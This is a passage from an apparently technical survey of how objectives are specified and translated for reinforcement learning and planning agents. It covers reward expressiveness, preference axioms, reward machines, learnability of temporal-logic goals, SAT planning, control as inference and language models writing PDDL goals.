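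In nearly every setting, rewards could not express some of the tasks. They could express more tasks under the looser version, in which acceptable policies may have different returns. Rewards could express fewer tasks as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The cleaning robot fits this pattern, since its two acceptable policies differ in both rooms.

These results show that the failures also occur outside contrived examples, but they are weak evidence of how often a designer will run into one, because the environments were tiny and few people want a random set of policies. If the designer wants one particular deterministic policy, a reward for it always exists, as Skalse and Abate show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). Giving 1 point for the chosen action in each state and 0 for every other action is enough. The limits matter when several quite different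 behaviours are acceptable, or when the designer cares how the reward ranks imperfect policies.

### Five axioms

A Markov reward can express preferences exactly when they satisfy the five axioms of Bowling and colleagues. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy them acts as if maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth. In the table, a gamble is a set of possible histories with a probability for each.

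| Axiom | Requirement | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | Bob the gardener can't compare "only tulips" with "two kinds, tulips not first" |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Route 1 beats route 2 because it is shorter, 2 beats 3 because it is drier, and 3 beats 1 because it is quieter |
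| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which is better | "Use as few moves as possible, with at most a 5% chance of a fall" |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y, and Y than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y | "No amount of saved time justifies any added risk of injuring someone" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | "Do a different job in each room" |

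The violation of independence is the least obvious. The parcel robot's short route takes 6 moves with a 10% chance of a fall, and the dry route takes 10 moves with none. Under a 5% limit, the dry route is better because the short one exceeds it. Mixing the dry route half and half with itself changes nothing, so that option still takes 10 moves. A coin toss between the short route and the dry route has a 5% chance of a fall and takes 8 moves on average. The coin toss satisfies the limit and is shorter on average, so the preference has reversed.

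The fifth axiom is easiest to read as an equation. If u is the utility of a history and t is a step that comes before it, then

u(t, then X) − u(t, then Y) = γ(t) × [u(X) − u(Y)]

For the cleaning robot, X could be "mop room 2" and Y "vacuum room 2". X is better if the robot has just vacuumed room 1, and Y is better if it has just mopped room 1. So the first step can reverse the preference, but multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot make a positive difference negative.

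When preferences satisfy the first four axioms but not the fifth, a reward that depends on the whole history can still express them. The designer can set each step's reward to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. In general, this dependence on history is not enough when preferences violate any of the first four axioms.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

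The axioms are hard to apply directly to a practical task. Skalse and Abate instead study when a Markov reward can rank all policies correctly for three kinds of task that designers often want.

The first kind has *several objectives*, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace them only if the designer's ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the scores. This rules out maximising the lowest expected score, maximising the number of scores that reach a threshold, and maximising one score while keeping another above a minimum. It also rules out *lexicographic* objectives, in which a second score matters only when the first is tied. The only exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when one objective always has the lowest score.

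As the previous section suggested, a designer could reward the robot at the end of an errand with the smaller of its speed and safety scores. This is possible if the state records both scores, but it isn't the same as maximising the smaller of the two expected scores. Suppose a robot tosses a coin before each errand and scores either 10 for speed and 0 for safety, or the reverse. Both expected scores are 5, but the smaller score on every errand is 0. A designer has to decide whether to combine the scores before or after averaging.

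The second kind is *risk-sensitive*. Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total points. The certain option is then worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble only 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, you cannot change which gambles a Markov reward favors without also changing how it ranks trajectories. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier, and neither affects which gambles are worth taking.

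A cautious agent's best choice depends on what it has already earned. With 100 points in hand, the certain option is worth √105 = 10.25 and the gamble is worth the average of √100 and √111, which is 10.27, so the agent should now gamble. If the state doesn't include the points earned so far, the agent can't tell the two situations apart.

The theorem covers trajectories that are impossible in a given building, so it is stricter than some designers need. If the agent never returns to an earlier state and each state can be reached in only one way, a designer who knows the environment can build any attitude to risk into the rewards. But those rewards may produce different behaviour in another building.

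The third kind of task concerns what the agent *could* do. For example, a robot that must "always be able to return to the hall" can't go through a door that locks behind it, but it never has to return. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. For any one building, an ordinary reward can express the task by penalising every state from which the robot can't reach the hall. But no single reward can express the task in all buildings if the task really depends on what is possible. Linear temporal logic, the language for conditions on a whole trajectory, doesn't solve the problem either, because its formulas refer only to what happens.

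Skalse and Abate consider a reward function written for one building unsatisfactory, because reinforcement learning is meant to cope with unknown environments. This objection is weaker if the designer has a reliable floor plan, but someone still has to list the states again whenever a lock changes.

### Comparing 17 forms of objective

If Markov rewards can't express a task, another form of objective might. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 forms and proved, for every ordered pair, whether the first is at least as expressive as the second. The table lists some of the differences.

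| Ranking | Can express it | Cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Three deterministic policies in strict order, in a world without chance | Markov reward, average reward | Temporal logic |
| A jump in rank after a tiny change in the policy | Temporal logic, average reward | Markov reward |
| A preference that depends only on the first few steps | Temporal logic, Markov reward | Average reward |
| "At least 50% likely", with no credit for more | A threshold applied to the expected return | Any score given to single trajectories |

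Average reward means the long-run average per step, which is why the first few steps have no effect on it.

Temporal logic fails the first test because a formula is either true or false. In a world without chance, a deterministic policy produces exactly one trajectory, so its score is either 1 or 0. Among any three such policies, at least two must therefore tie. This means one formula can't rank the 10-move dry route above the 22-move detour and the detour above staying in the hall. A Markov reward can, by giving 100 points for delivery and subtracting 1 per move.

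To see why Markov rewards fail the second test, suppose a robot patrols forever and steps on the wet patch with probability p on each round. It satisfies "never step on the wet patch" with probability 1 if p is 0, but with probability 0 if p is even slightly higher, because it will eventually step there. Under temporal logic, p = 0 therefore ranks first and all other values tie for last.

With a Markov reward that subtracts 1 point for each wet step and a discount factor of 0.99 per round, the expected loss is 100p, which shrinks smoothly to 0 as p does. Other Markov rewards behave the same way, because a tiny change in a policy can change its expected return only slightly. So if all positive values of p had the same return, p = 0 would have that return too.

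The last row of the table distinguishes "at least 50% likely" from "as likely as possible". Suppose three policies deliver a parcel with probabilities of 40%, 60% and 90%. A designer who only wants at least 50% treats the last two as equal and prefers both to the first. If a trajectory scores d when it ends in delivery and n when it doesn't, a policy that delivers with probability p has an expected score of n + p(d − n). The 60% and 90% policies tie only if d equals n, but then the 40% policy ties with them too. The designer can get the right ranking only by applying the threshold after averaging. Neither Markov rewards nor temporal logic can express this preference, because both score single trajectories and then average.

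Temporal logic, average reward and *reward machines* (rewards with a small memory added) can each express a ranking that the other two can't.

### Adding memory

Designers can remove many of these limits by including more information in the state. For "always move in the same direction", they can record the robot's last direction and give it 1 point for repeating that direction. On a grid of 100 cells, this raises the number of states from 100 to about 400. For the cleaning robot, they only need to record the last job and reward the robot for doing a different one.

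Memory also helps with some tasks that involve risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 point at random and then chooses between an action worth 0 and one worth 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total minus a multiple of the variance. If the agent always takes the extra point, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. The second policy scores higher when the designer multiplies the variance by more than 2, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

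Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, turn this idea into a general method. They add a number called the *stock* to the state. If the stock is c and the agent receives reward r, the new stock is

c′ = (c + r) / γ

Without discounting, this is the total so far. With discounting, dividing by γ converts earlier rewards into their equivalent at the current step. An agent whose objective is to maximise the square root of its total can now distinguish having 0 points from having 100.

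The method also tracks the whole distribution of possible returns, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tracks only the average. This lets it handle objectives such as maximising the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, or keeping the total close to a target. The starting stock can set the target. For example, an agent that starts with a stock of −20 and aims to finish with 0 is aiming for 20 points. By setting targets this way, researchers could get a single trained agent to reach various final scores in the video game Pong.

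The stock can take a great many values, so the agent has much more to learn than it would from the original state. Memory also doesn't help a gardener who can't compare two outcomes.

### Putting safety first

Lexicographic objectives violate continuity, but a list of numbers compared in order of priority can still represent them if the preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Hausner published this result in 1954, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on it.

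They study the case of one outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. Two numbers are then enough. The unsafe outcome has the value (−1, 0), and every safe outcome has the value (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. Suppose a fall is the unsafe outcome, and a successful trip by the short route is worth 14 points. The expected values are

- short route: (−0.1, 12.6)
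- dry route: (0, 10)

The dry route is better on the first number, so it wins whatever the second number is, even if the parcel is worth a million points.

As with ordinary rewards, if later steps are discounted, such objectives have a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. This isn't true of constrained objectives. Under the 5% limit on falls, for example, the best policy chooses randomly between the two routes.

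In a known, fixed environment, a designer may be able to get the same behaviour from an ordinary penalty, such as deducting more than 20 points for a fall in the parcel problem.

A strict priority can also be worse than a large penalty. Suppose every delivery trip has a one-in-a-billion risk of injuring someone, while standing in the hall has none. The best lexicographic policy is then never to deliver anything. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that these objectives suit only cases where the designer would accept no trade-off, which may be uncommon in practice.

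One remedy is to let the agent give up a specified amount of a higher-priority objective to improve a lower-priority one. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes earlier work by Wray and colleagues that does this. With the tolerance set to one in a million, the robot could make its deliveries.

Slack also helps when the agent has to learn its estimates. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that compares actions first by how many norm violations it expects and last by its ordinary reward. If the estimates of violations contain small errors, exact ties may be rare, so the reward may hardly ever affect the choice.

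Rewards are easily mislabeled as lexicographic. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas and grades each idea on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. An idea that meets all five primary items therefore earns 5, regardless of how many secondary items it meets, while an idea that meets only three primary items but all four secondary ones earns 7. The second idea ranks higher, which reverses the stated priority of primary items over secondary ones.

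Five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would rank any two ideas correctly, because the four secondary items together are worth less than one primary item. But averaging these scores over many ideas can rank policies incorrectly. Suppose one policy always meets all four primary items and no secondary ones, for an average of 20. Another always meets all four secondary items, but meets only three primary items on one idea in ten. Its average is 5 × 3.9 + 4 = 23.5, so it scores higher despite doing worse on the primary items.

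### Whether the inexpressible tasks are reasonable

If no reward function can express a task, the designer's preferences may make little sense. Circular preferences are the clearest case. An agent that prefers route 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 has no best route, and no form of specification can give it one. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are reasonable.

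Some of these objectives look odd for one robot but sensible for an organisation. If an insurer allows a company's robots to fall on 5% of trips, sending half the robots by the short route is a normal way to use the allowance, even though it seems strange to let a coin toss decide whether a single robot risks a fall. A threshold such as "at least 50% likely" also makes sense when a contract or regulation sets the standard and the designer gets nothing for exceeding it.

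Incomplete preferences are also hard to dismiss as irrational. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may be impossible to compare. Their theorem shows that a single reward can't represent such preferences, not that the preferences are mistaken.

Preferences about states that the agent never reaches are usually a modelling problem. If the designer cares what the robot would do after somebody pushes it into the side room, the model should give that event a small probability, so that the robot's behaviour there affects its return.

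### What more expressive forms cost

With a Markov reward, the solver can calculate values backwards because the value of a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. More expressive objectives often lose this advantage or keep it only by enlarging the state.

Learning algorithms exist for many of the tasks that Markov rewards can't express, including lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive ones, though most handle only one type. Skalse and Abate suggest a more general approach for tasks with several objectives. If the formula that combines the expected scores is smooth, a learner can adjust its policy in whichever direction raises the result. A smooth approximation to "maximise the worst score" would qualify, but a strict priority or a sharp threshold would not.

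Some of the expressive power that Subramani and colleagues found also depends on unrealistic assumptions. One form of objective applies an arbitrary formula to the expected totals of several rewards. To reach its full expressive power, it may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. In an environment with 20 states and 4 actions, that would be 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 rewards.

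Another form uses only one reward function but applies an arbitrary function to the return of each trajectory. The proof of its expressive power uses rewards that give every trajectory a different return. The return then identifies the trajectory, so the function can assign any score to any trajectory. Such an objective would help a learner little, because two trajectories with almost the same return could have completely different scores.

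## Translating an objective from one form into another

A designer often has an objective in one form and a solver that takes another. For example, the designer may have a goal test but a robot that learns from rewards, or a planning problem but a fast program for answering logical queries. Keyder and Geffner translate one form into another by compiling soft goals into action costs.

A translation should at least preserve the best behaviour. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that is best under the new specification is also best under the old one. For a learner, this must hold for any probabilities in the environment, because the designer doesn't know them when writing the reward. Several popular translations do not meet this requirement.

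### From a goal test to a reward

There are two common ways to turn a goal test into a reward. The designer can give 1 point on arrival and nothing otherwise, or subtract 1 point for every move until the agent arrives. The results depend on the discount factor:

| Reward | Discount factor | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival | 1 | Maximises the chance of arriving, however long it takes |
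| 1 on arrival | Below 1 | Trades the chance of arriving against speed |
| −1 per move until arrival | 1 | Minimises the expected number of moves, among policies that are certain to arrive |
| −1 per move until arrival | Below 1 | Makes the same trade as the second row |

In a deterministic world, the objectives in the last three rows all produce a shortest path, while the objective in the first row is met by any path that reaches the goal. The objectives differ more when actions can fail.

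Suppose the parcel robot gets 1 point for delivering A, and let g be the discount factor, applied once per move. The short route, with 6 moves and a 0.9 chance of success, is worth 0.9g⁶, and the dry route, with 10 moves and no risk, is worth g¹⁰. The two are equal when g⁴ = 0.9, or g ≈ 0.974.

| g | Short route | Dry route | Highest risk of a fall worth taking to save 4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
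| 0.999 | 0.895 | 0.990 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.847 | 0.904 | 3.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.662 | 0.599 | 18.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.478 | 0.349 | 34.4% |

The translation added a tradeoff between speed and risk, neither of which was in the goal test. A designer who picks 0.95 because training runs faster accepts almost a one-in-five chance of losing the parcel to save four moves.

Switching to a cost per move doesn't avoid this. With discounting, n moves have a total cost of (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g), and a robot that falls and never arrives has a total cost of 1/(1 − g). The expected cost is (1 − 0.9g⁶)/(1 − g) for the short route and (1 − g¹⁰)/(1 − g) for the dry one. Each is the earlier value subtracted from 1 and divided by 1 − g, so the choice still changes at g = 0.974.

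Without discounting, a robot that never arrives accumulates infinite cost, so the dry route is the better choice. But if the cleaner locks the dry route, every remaining policy has an infinite expected cost, so the robot has no reason to try the wet patch rather than stand still. A reward of 1 on arrival handles this case better, because it favors a 90% chance of delivery over no chance.

As in the staircase example, the cost per move has to continue after a fall. Otherwise the robot would choose the short route even if it fell every time. If the cost continues up to a time limit of H moves, the short route's average cost is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1H, which exceeds 10 only when H is above 46. The time limit determines how much risk the robot takes, much as the discount factor did.

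### When no discount factor is right

A designer who knows the building's probabilities can easily fix this by moving g close enough to 1. For the parcel robot, any value above 0.974 works. If the designer doesn't know the probabilities, they can't tell how close to 1 g has to be.

Suppose the dry route has a sticky door that opens on each push with probability p. The robot gets through eventually, so this route still has the highest chance of success. Waiting at the door multiplies its value by

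pg / (1 − (1 − p)g)

With g = 0.99 and a door that opens on one push in 100, this factor is about 0.5. The dry route is then worth 0.45 and the short one 0.85, so the robot crosses the wet patch. Raising g to 0.9999 fixes this, because the dry route is then worth 0.99 and the short one 0.90. But if the door opens on only one push in 100,000, the dry route is worth 0.09 and the robot crosses the wet patch again.

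Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem in every environment, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. Their proof starts with a waiting state that the agent never leaves, so a correct reward has to score waiting lower than walking straight to the goal. They then change the probabilities slightly, so that a waiting agent has a very small chance of moving to the goal at each step, and the direct walk occasionally fails. Waiting is now certain to succeed eventually, but success comes so late that the discounted return hardly changes. The direct walk therefore still scores higher, although waiting is now more likely to reach the goal.

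Average reward works for this goal. The designer gives 1 point for every step after the agent has reached the goal. The long-run average is 1 for a run that reaches the goal and 0 for one that doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of success. But a run scores 1 whether it reaches the goal after 10 moves or 10 million.

### From a temporal formula to a reward machine

A temporal goal such as "visit security, then the side room, and never touch the wet patch" depends on the past, so a Markov reward on the robot's position can't express it. The standard solution is to build an *automaton*, a small machine that reads events one at a time and remembers only what the formula needs. For this goal, it needs to remember whether the robot has signed in:

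| Machine state | The robot enters | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Security | Signed in | 0 |
| Start | The wet patch | Failed | 0 |
| Signed in | The side room | Done | 1 |
| Signed in | The wet patch | Failed | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine where it is and earns nothing. "Done" and "Failed" end the episode.

An automaton with rewards attached is called a *reward machine*. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of states, a start state, a set of final states, a rule for moving between states and a rule for the reward. In the paper's example, which is almost the same as this one, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The designer also writes a *labelling function*, which detects events, for instance by outputting "security" when the robot is in a certain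 cell.

To use the machine with an ordinary learner, the designer adds its state to the robot's own. With 100 cells and two machine states in which the robot is still working, there are 200 combinations. In this larger environment the reward is Markov again, and every policy has the same return that the machine assigns to it. With a discount factor of 1, that return is the probability of completing the task. With a lower discount factor, the return again involves a trade-off between speed and risk.

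To build the table, the designer has to settle details that the English sentence left open. This robot may enter the side room before signing in, as long as it comes back later. If that should count as a failure, the table needs another row. "Never" also applies only until the machine reaches "Done", so the robot may walk through the water on its way home.

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. It can require three visits to the kitchen, but it can't require as many visits to the kitchen as to the side room. The machine can also become very large, especially for formulas about the future. De Giacomo and colleagues use pure-past logic to make it smaller.

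Goals that never end, such as "return to the charger again and again, forever", are harder to translate. A robot that returns once every million steps satisfies this goal, but any reward machine that uses average reward will give it almost the same score as a robot that never returns. A policy with a 99% chance of returning often and a 1% chance of never returning can therefore outscore one that is certain to keep returning, but rarely. Alur and colleagues use this to prove that no single reward machine with average reward is right for this goal in every environment. Researchers have found translations that work if the discount factor, or a similar setting, is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the unknown probabilities, as it did with the sticky door.

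### Letting the learner see the machine

Learning algorithms usually treat the reward as a black box. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody had to program it, so there is little reason to hide the program from the learner. After every step, a learner that has the machine can work out what would have happened in each of the machine's other states. Suppose the robot enters the side room before signing in. An ordinary learner would record only that this earned nothing, but one with the machine can also work out that the same step would have earned 1 point after signing in, so the learner has already learned how to finish the task when the robot first finds security.

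This method still converges to a best policy when the world is finite and the values are stored in a table. A second method learns a separate skill, such as "get coffee", for each transition in the machine, and a higher-level policy that chooses among the skills. It often learns faster at first but can settle on a worse policy, because each skill takes the quickest way to its own subgoal. In the coffee task, the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one is closer to the office.

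Both effects appeared in tests with a simulated cheetah-like robot, which had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as often as it could. The learner that reused its experience averaged 9 laps by the end of training. The one with separate skills managed around 6, because it ran at full speed to each point and overshot. A standard learning algorithm that received the machine's state, but neither reused experience in this way nor learned separate skills, was no better than random after 30 million steps. On a second task, running to one distant point through a chain of markers, the learner with separate skills did best. The robot gained nothing on this task by slowing down between subgoals, and reusing experience rarely yielded extra reward.

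These methods need more computation per step. Someone also has to write the labelling function, which can be difficult when the robot's input is a stream of measurements. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the labels with formulas on the raw state, such as "x is at least 2 and below 3". In the paper's tests, these symbolic machines gave exactly the same results as ordinary ones when both started from the same random seed. They led to optimal policies in finite worlds and good but not optimal ones in continuous worlds. They did better than a deep learning baseline that had no machine and received the last 100 observations instead.

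For a designer writing the machine by hand, this mostly moves the work of defining terms like "side room" from the labelling function to the formula. The larger gain is that a program can learn the formulas. Krug and Neider's learner starts with a one-state machine. Whenever the machine predicts the wrong reward, the learner stores that trajectory and searches for the smallest machine that fits every stored example. In the finite office world, it recovered a machine equivalent to the true one on everything that could happen. In the continuous version, some boundaries of a learned room were off by up to about 0.002 units. The learner translates rewards back into a readable specification, which could help someone who has inherited a reward function without an explanation.

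### Why "eventually" comes with no guaranteed number of trials

Even a correct translation doesn't guarantee that a learner will find a good policy in a reasonable time. The usual guarantee, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), is that after N steps of experience the learner will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have a policy within ε of the best. N may depend on δ, ε and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

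*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula in linear temporal logic has such a guarantee only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Dry for the first 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually at the desk" and "always dry" do not.

The argument uses two environments that look the same. Suppose a robot faces two stuck doors. One leads to the desk and the other to a stairwell the robot can't leave. Each push opens a door with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In the first building the desk is behind the left door, and in the second it is behind the right. A robot that knew which building it was in could reach the desk with certainty by pushing the correct door until it opened.

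Until a door opens, the robot has no evidence about which building it is in, so in at least one of them its guess is right no more than half the time. The probability that no door opens in N pushes is (1 − p)ᴺ. For the robot to be wrong with probability at most δ, half of this number must be no larger than δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For 90% confidence, the robot needs at least 161 pushes if p is 1%, about 16,100 if p is 0.01%, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because a door could always be stickier, no N chosen in advance is enough for every building. When Yang and colleagues tested published learning algorithms, the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate also kept rising as p fell.

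Discounted rewards do have PAC guarantees, because the discounted objective gives almost no weight to rewards that arrive late. In the door example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a door that opens once in a million pushes, even the correct door is worth only about 0.0001 points, so a robot that picks the wrong one is still within about 0.0001 points of the best policy.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that goals of the form "always stay safe" have no PAC guarantee. They also showed that adding memory to the environment can't turn such a goal into a discounted reward whose nearly best policies are always nearly best for the original goal. A small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small loss under a discounted reward, but under "always dry" it can turn certain success into certain failure, as in the earlier example of the endless patrol.

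Yang and colleagues describe four ways to get some guarantee back:

- *Set a deadline.* "At the desk within 500 steps" is settled after 500 steps, so it has a PAC guarantee.
- *Learn something about the environment first.* If the designer knows that no possible event has a probability below 1%, there is a limit to how sticky a door can be.
- *Accept whatever accuracy the learner reaches.* After a fixed amount of training, the learner reports how far its policy might be from the best. In the worst case, the report is that it could be as bad as possible.
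- *Change the logic.* In one variant, each "eventually" or "always" expires at a random time. Yang and colleagues leave open whether all such variants are learnable.

For most errands, a deadline is the simplest choice. Like a discount factor, it changes the goal, but it does so in units that the designer can judge. If a door opens on 1% of pushes, a limit of 100 pushes gives a 63% chance of getting through, and a limit of 500 gives 99.3%. A finite-trace logic such as LTLf is enough only if the designer also limits the length of trajectories.

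### From a planning problem to a logical query

A designer can translate a planning problem into a query about whether a set of statements can all be true together. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced this method, *planning as satisfiability*, in 1992. It lets the designer use a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true.

The designer first fixes a number of steps, T. The formula has one true-or-false variable for every fact at every moment and one for every action at every step. It then combines five kinds of statement:

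1. The facts of the start state hold at time 0.
2. The goal conditions hold at time T.
3. If an action happens at step t, its preconditions hold just before it and its effects just after.
4. A fact changes only if some action at that step changes it.
5. At most one action happens at each step.

If the SAT solver can make all of this true, the action variables it sets to true form a plan. If not, the designer increases T by 1 and runs the solver again.

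The three-block Sussman anomaly has 12 facts and 18 possible moves, so for T = 3 there are 12 × 4 + 18 × 3 = 102 variables. The answer is "no" for 0, 1 and 2 steps and "yes" for 3, where the true action variables are the three moves of the shortest plan. The solver doesn't need to order the goal conditions, because it solves for all the steps of the plan together.

The translation preserves plans exactly, and trying each T in turn finds a plan with the fewest actions. It ignores action costs unless the designer uses a solver that can also minimise a sum. It also makes it harder to tell when no plan exists, because a "no" at T = 50 rules out only plans of 50 steps or fewer. To rule out all plans, the designer needs an upper limit on the length of the shortest plan. The only obvious one is the number of states minus 1, which is 1,020,099 for the two-parcel problem.

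The fourth kind of statement is the easiest to forget. Without it, the solver can put parcel A on the desk at time 1 with no action, because nothing in the formula forbids it. The query tests whether success is possible, so the solver will use any freedom the designer leaves. For the same reason, the basic form of the method doesn't suit actions with uncertain outcomes. If the formula allows the robot either to fall or to stay upright on the wet patch, the solver can set the outcome to "stay upright" and return the short route as a weak plan, one that works only with luck.

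### Success as evidence

A probabilistic query can account for the chance that the robot will fall. In this approach, called *control as inference*, we suppose that the robot succeeded and ask which actions probably led to that success.

The obvious query is for the probability of each action given success, but the answer also depends on how often the robot takes each action. Suppose parcel A arrives 90% of the time by the short route and always by the dry route. If the robot is equally likely to take either route and we learn that parcel A arrived, the probability that it took the short route is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47%. The query barely favours the dry route, even though that is the better choice for a robot that only has to deliver. If the robot took the short route 80% of the time, the probability would be 78%, and the query would favour the worse route. A designer who wants the highest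 chance of success should ask how probable success is given each action.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes a version that also handles rewards. It adds an imaginary yes-or-no observation to every step, which is "yes" with probability eʳ, where r is the step's reward. The rewards must be zero or negative so that this is a valid probability. If every observation is "yes", the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

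(its probability in the environment) × e^(its total reward)

When each action has only one possible outcome, the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest total reward, so inference and planning agree. Suppose the robot can take the dry route in 10 moves or the detour in 22, each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, and both routes are equally likely before rewards are considered. The dry route is then e¹² (about 163,000) times as probable as the detour.

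Dividing every number by 10 would change nothing with an ordinary reward function, but here it makes the robot more random. If each move subtracts 0.1 instead, the dry route is only e¹·² ≈ 3.3 times as probable, and a robot that acts on these probabilities takes the detour 23% of the time.

When actions can fail, the method also becomes optimistic. Suppose delivering A is worth 20 points, each move subtracts 1 and a fall subtracts 100. A successful short trip is worth 14, a fall is worth −106 and the dry route is worth 10. The short route's expected return is 0.9 × 14 − 0.1 × 106 = 2, so the robot should clearly stay dry. Inference instead compares these weights:

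- short route: 0.9 × e¹⁴ + 0.1 × e⁻¹⁰⁶
- dry route: e¹⁰

Subtracting 20 from every total makes the rewards negative, as the method requires, and doesn't affect the comparison. The first weight is about 49 times the second, so the robot takes the short route with 98% probability.

The fall contributes almost nothing to the sum, and raising its penalty to a million points would make no noticeable difference. The short route would remain the more probable choice as long as it succeeded more than e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the time. Assuming success changes the estimate of the floor as well as the choice of route, because if everything went well, the robot almost certainly didn't slip.

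The same problem appears in the formula for the value of an action. An ordinary learner adds the reward to the average value of the next state, but exact inference adds it to the logarithm of the average of e^(value), which one very good outcome can dominate even if terrible outcomes are more likely. Levine notes that this leads to risk-seeking behaviour and recommends an approximate method called *variational inference*, which keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and lets the assumption of success change only the robot's actions. The two routes' values then return to 2 and 10, and the robot takes the short route with a probability of about 0.03%.

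That correction helps when the robot knows the probabilities. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that the approach can still fail when the robot has to learn them. In the paper's example, an agent repeatedly chooses among many actions. The first always gives 1 point. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, but the agent doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. Trying the second action once reveals which value it gives. At worst the agent gets −2 instead of 1, a loss of 3 points, and at best it gains an extra point every time from then on.

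If both possibilities are equally likely, the second action is worth 0 on average, and the inference method uses only this average. With 100 other actions worth about 1 each, it picks the second action with a probability of 1 / (1 + 100e), or 0.4%, so it needs about 270 attempts on average to try that action, although a single try would reveal its value. *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, picks one of the two situations at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and takes the best action for that situation. It therefore tries the second action half the time and usually reveals its value within a few attempts.

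## Deriving the specification from words or human judgements

The translations so far start from a formal objective. Often the designer has only a sentence, such as "bring both parcels and stay out of the water", or can recognise good behaviour but not define it. The designer can then have a language model write the specification, have a program learn a reward from people's judgements, or leave the objective in prose for a model to interpret.

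### From a request to a planning goal

A language model can write a planning problem that is syntactically valid and solvable but doesn't describe the task the user had in mind. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens, using a benchmark of 145,918 plain-language descriptions paired with correct PDDL problems. Of the problems that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% matched the description.

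Comparing the text of two goals isn't enough to tell whether they mean the same thing. With three blocks, adding "C on the table" to the goal {A on B, B on C} doesn't change its meaning, because C can't be anywhere else. Zuo and colleagues therefore add every implied fact to both goals, then try to match the objects in one problem with those in the other, so that different names don't count as errors.

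Many of the errors were technical. The models often declared object types that the domain file didn't define, probably because published versions of the same domains use them. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these errors.

Newer models get nearly all of these tasks right. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models about 60 of the benchmark's problems, with up to three attempts at each and feedback between attempts. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% after seeing one worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right. In both studies, the models received a finished domain file, so they only had to write the objects, the start state and the goal.

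The results are harder to interpret for problems that involve time or numbers. The automatic checks accepted 93–100% of what the two newer models wrote, but only 7–25% matched the reference exactly. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, but Rosa and colleagues had no test of equivalence for these domains. The errors they did find included a missing or wrong quantity to minimise, which a planner can't detect.

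One of the checks used a language model to compare each problem with its description. When the researchers reviewed 24 verdicts by GPT-4.1-mini, they agreed with 13. It had accepted 3 unfaithful problems and rejected 8 faithful ones. Rejecting a faithful problem can do harm because the model then tries to repair a correct draft. On one set of problems, exact matches fell from 67% to 57% after the repairs.

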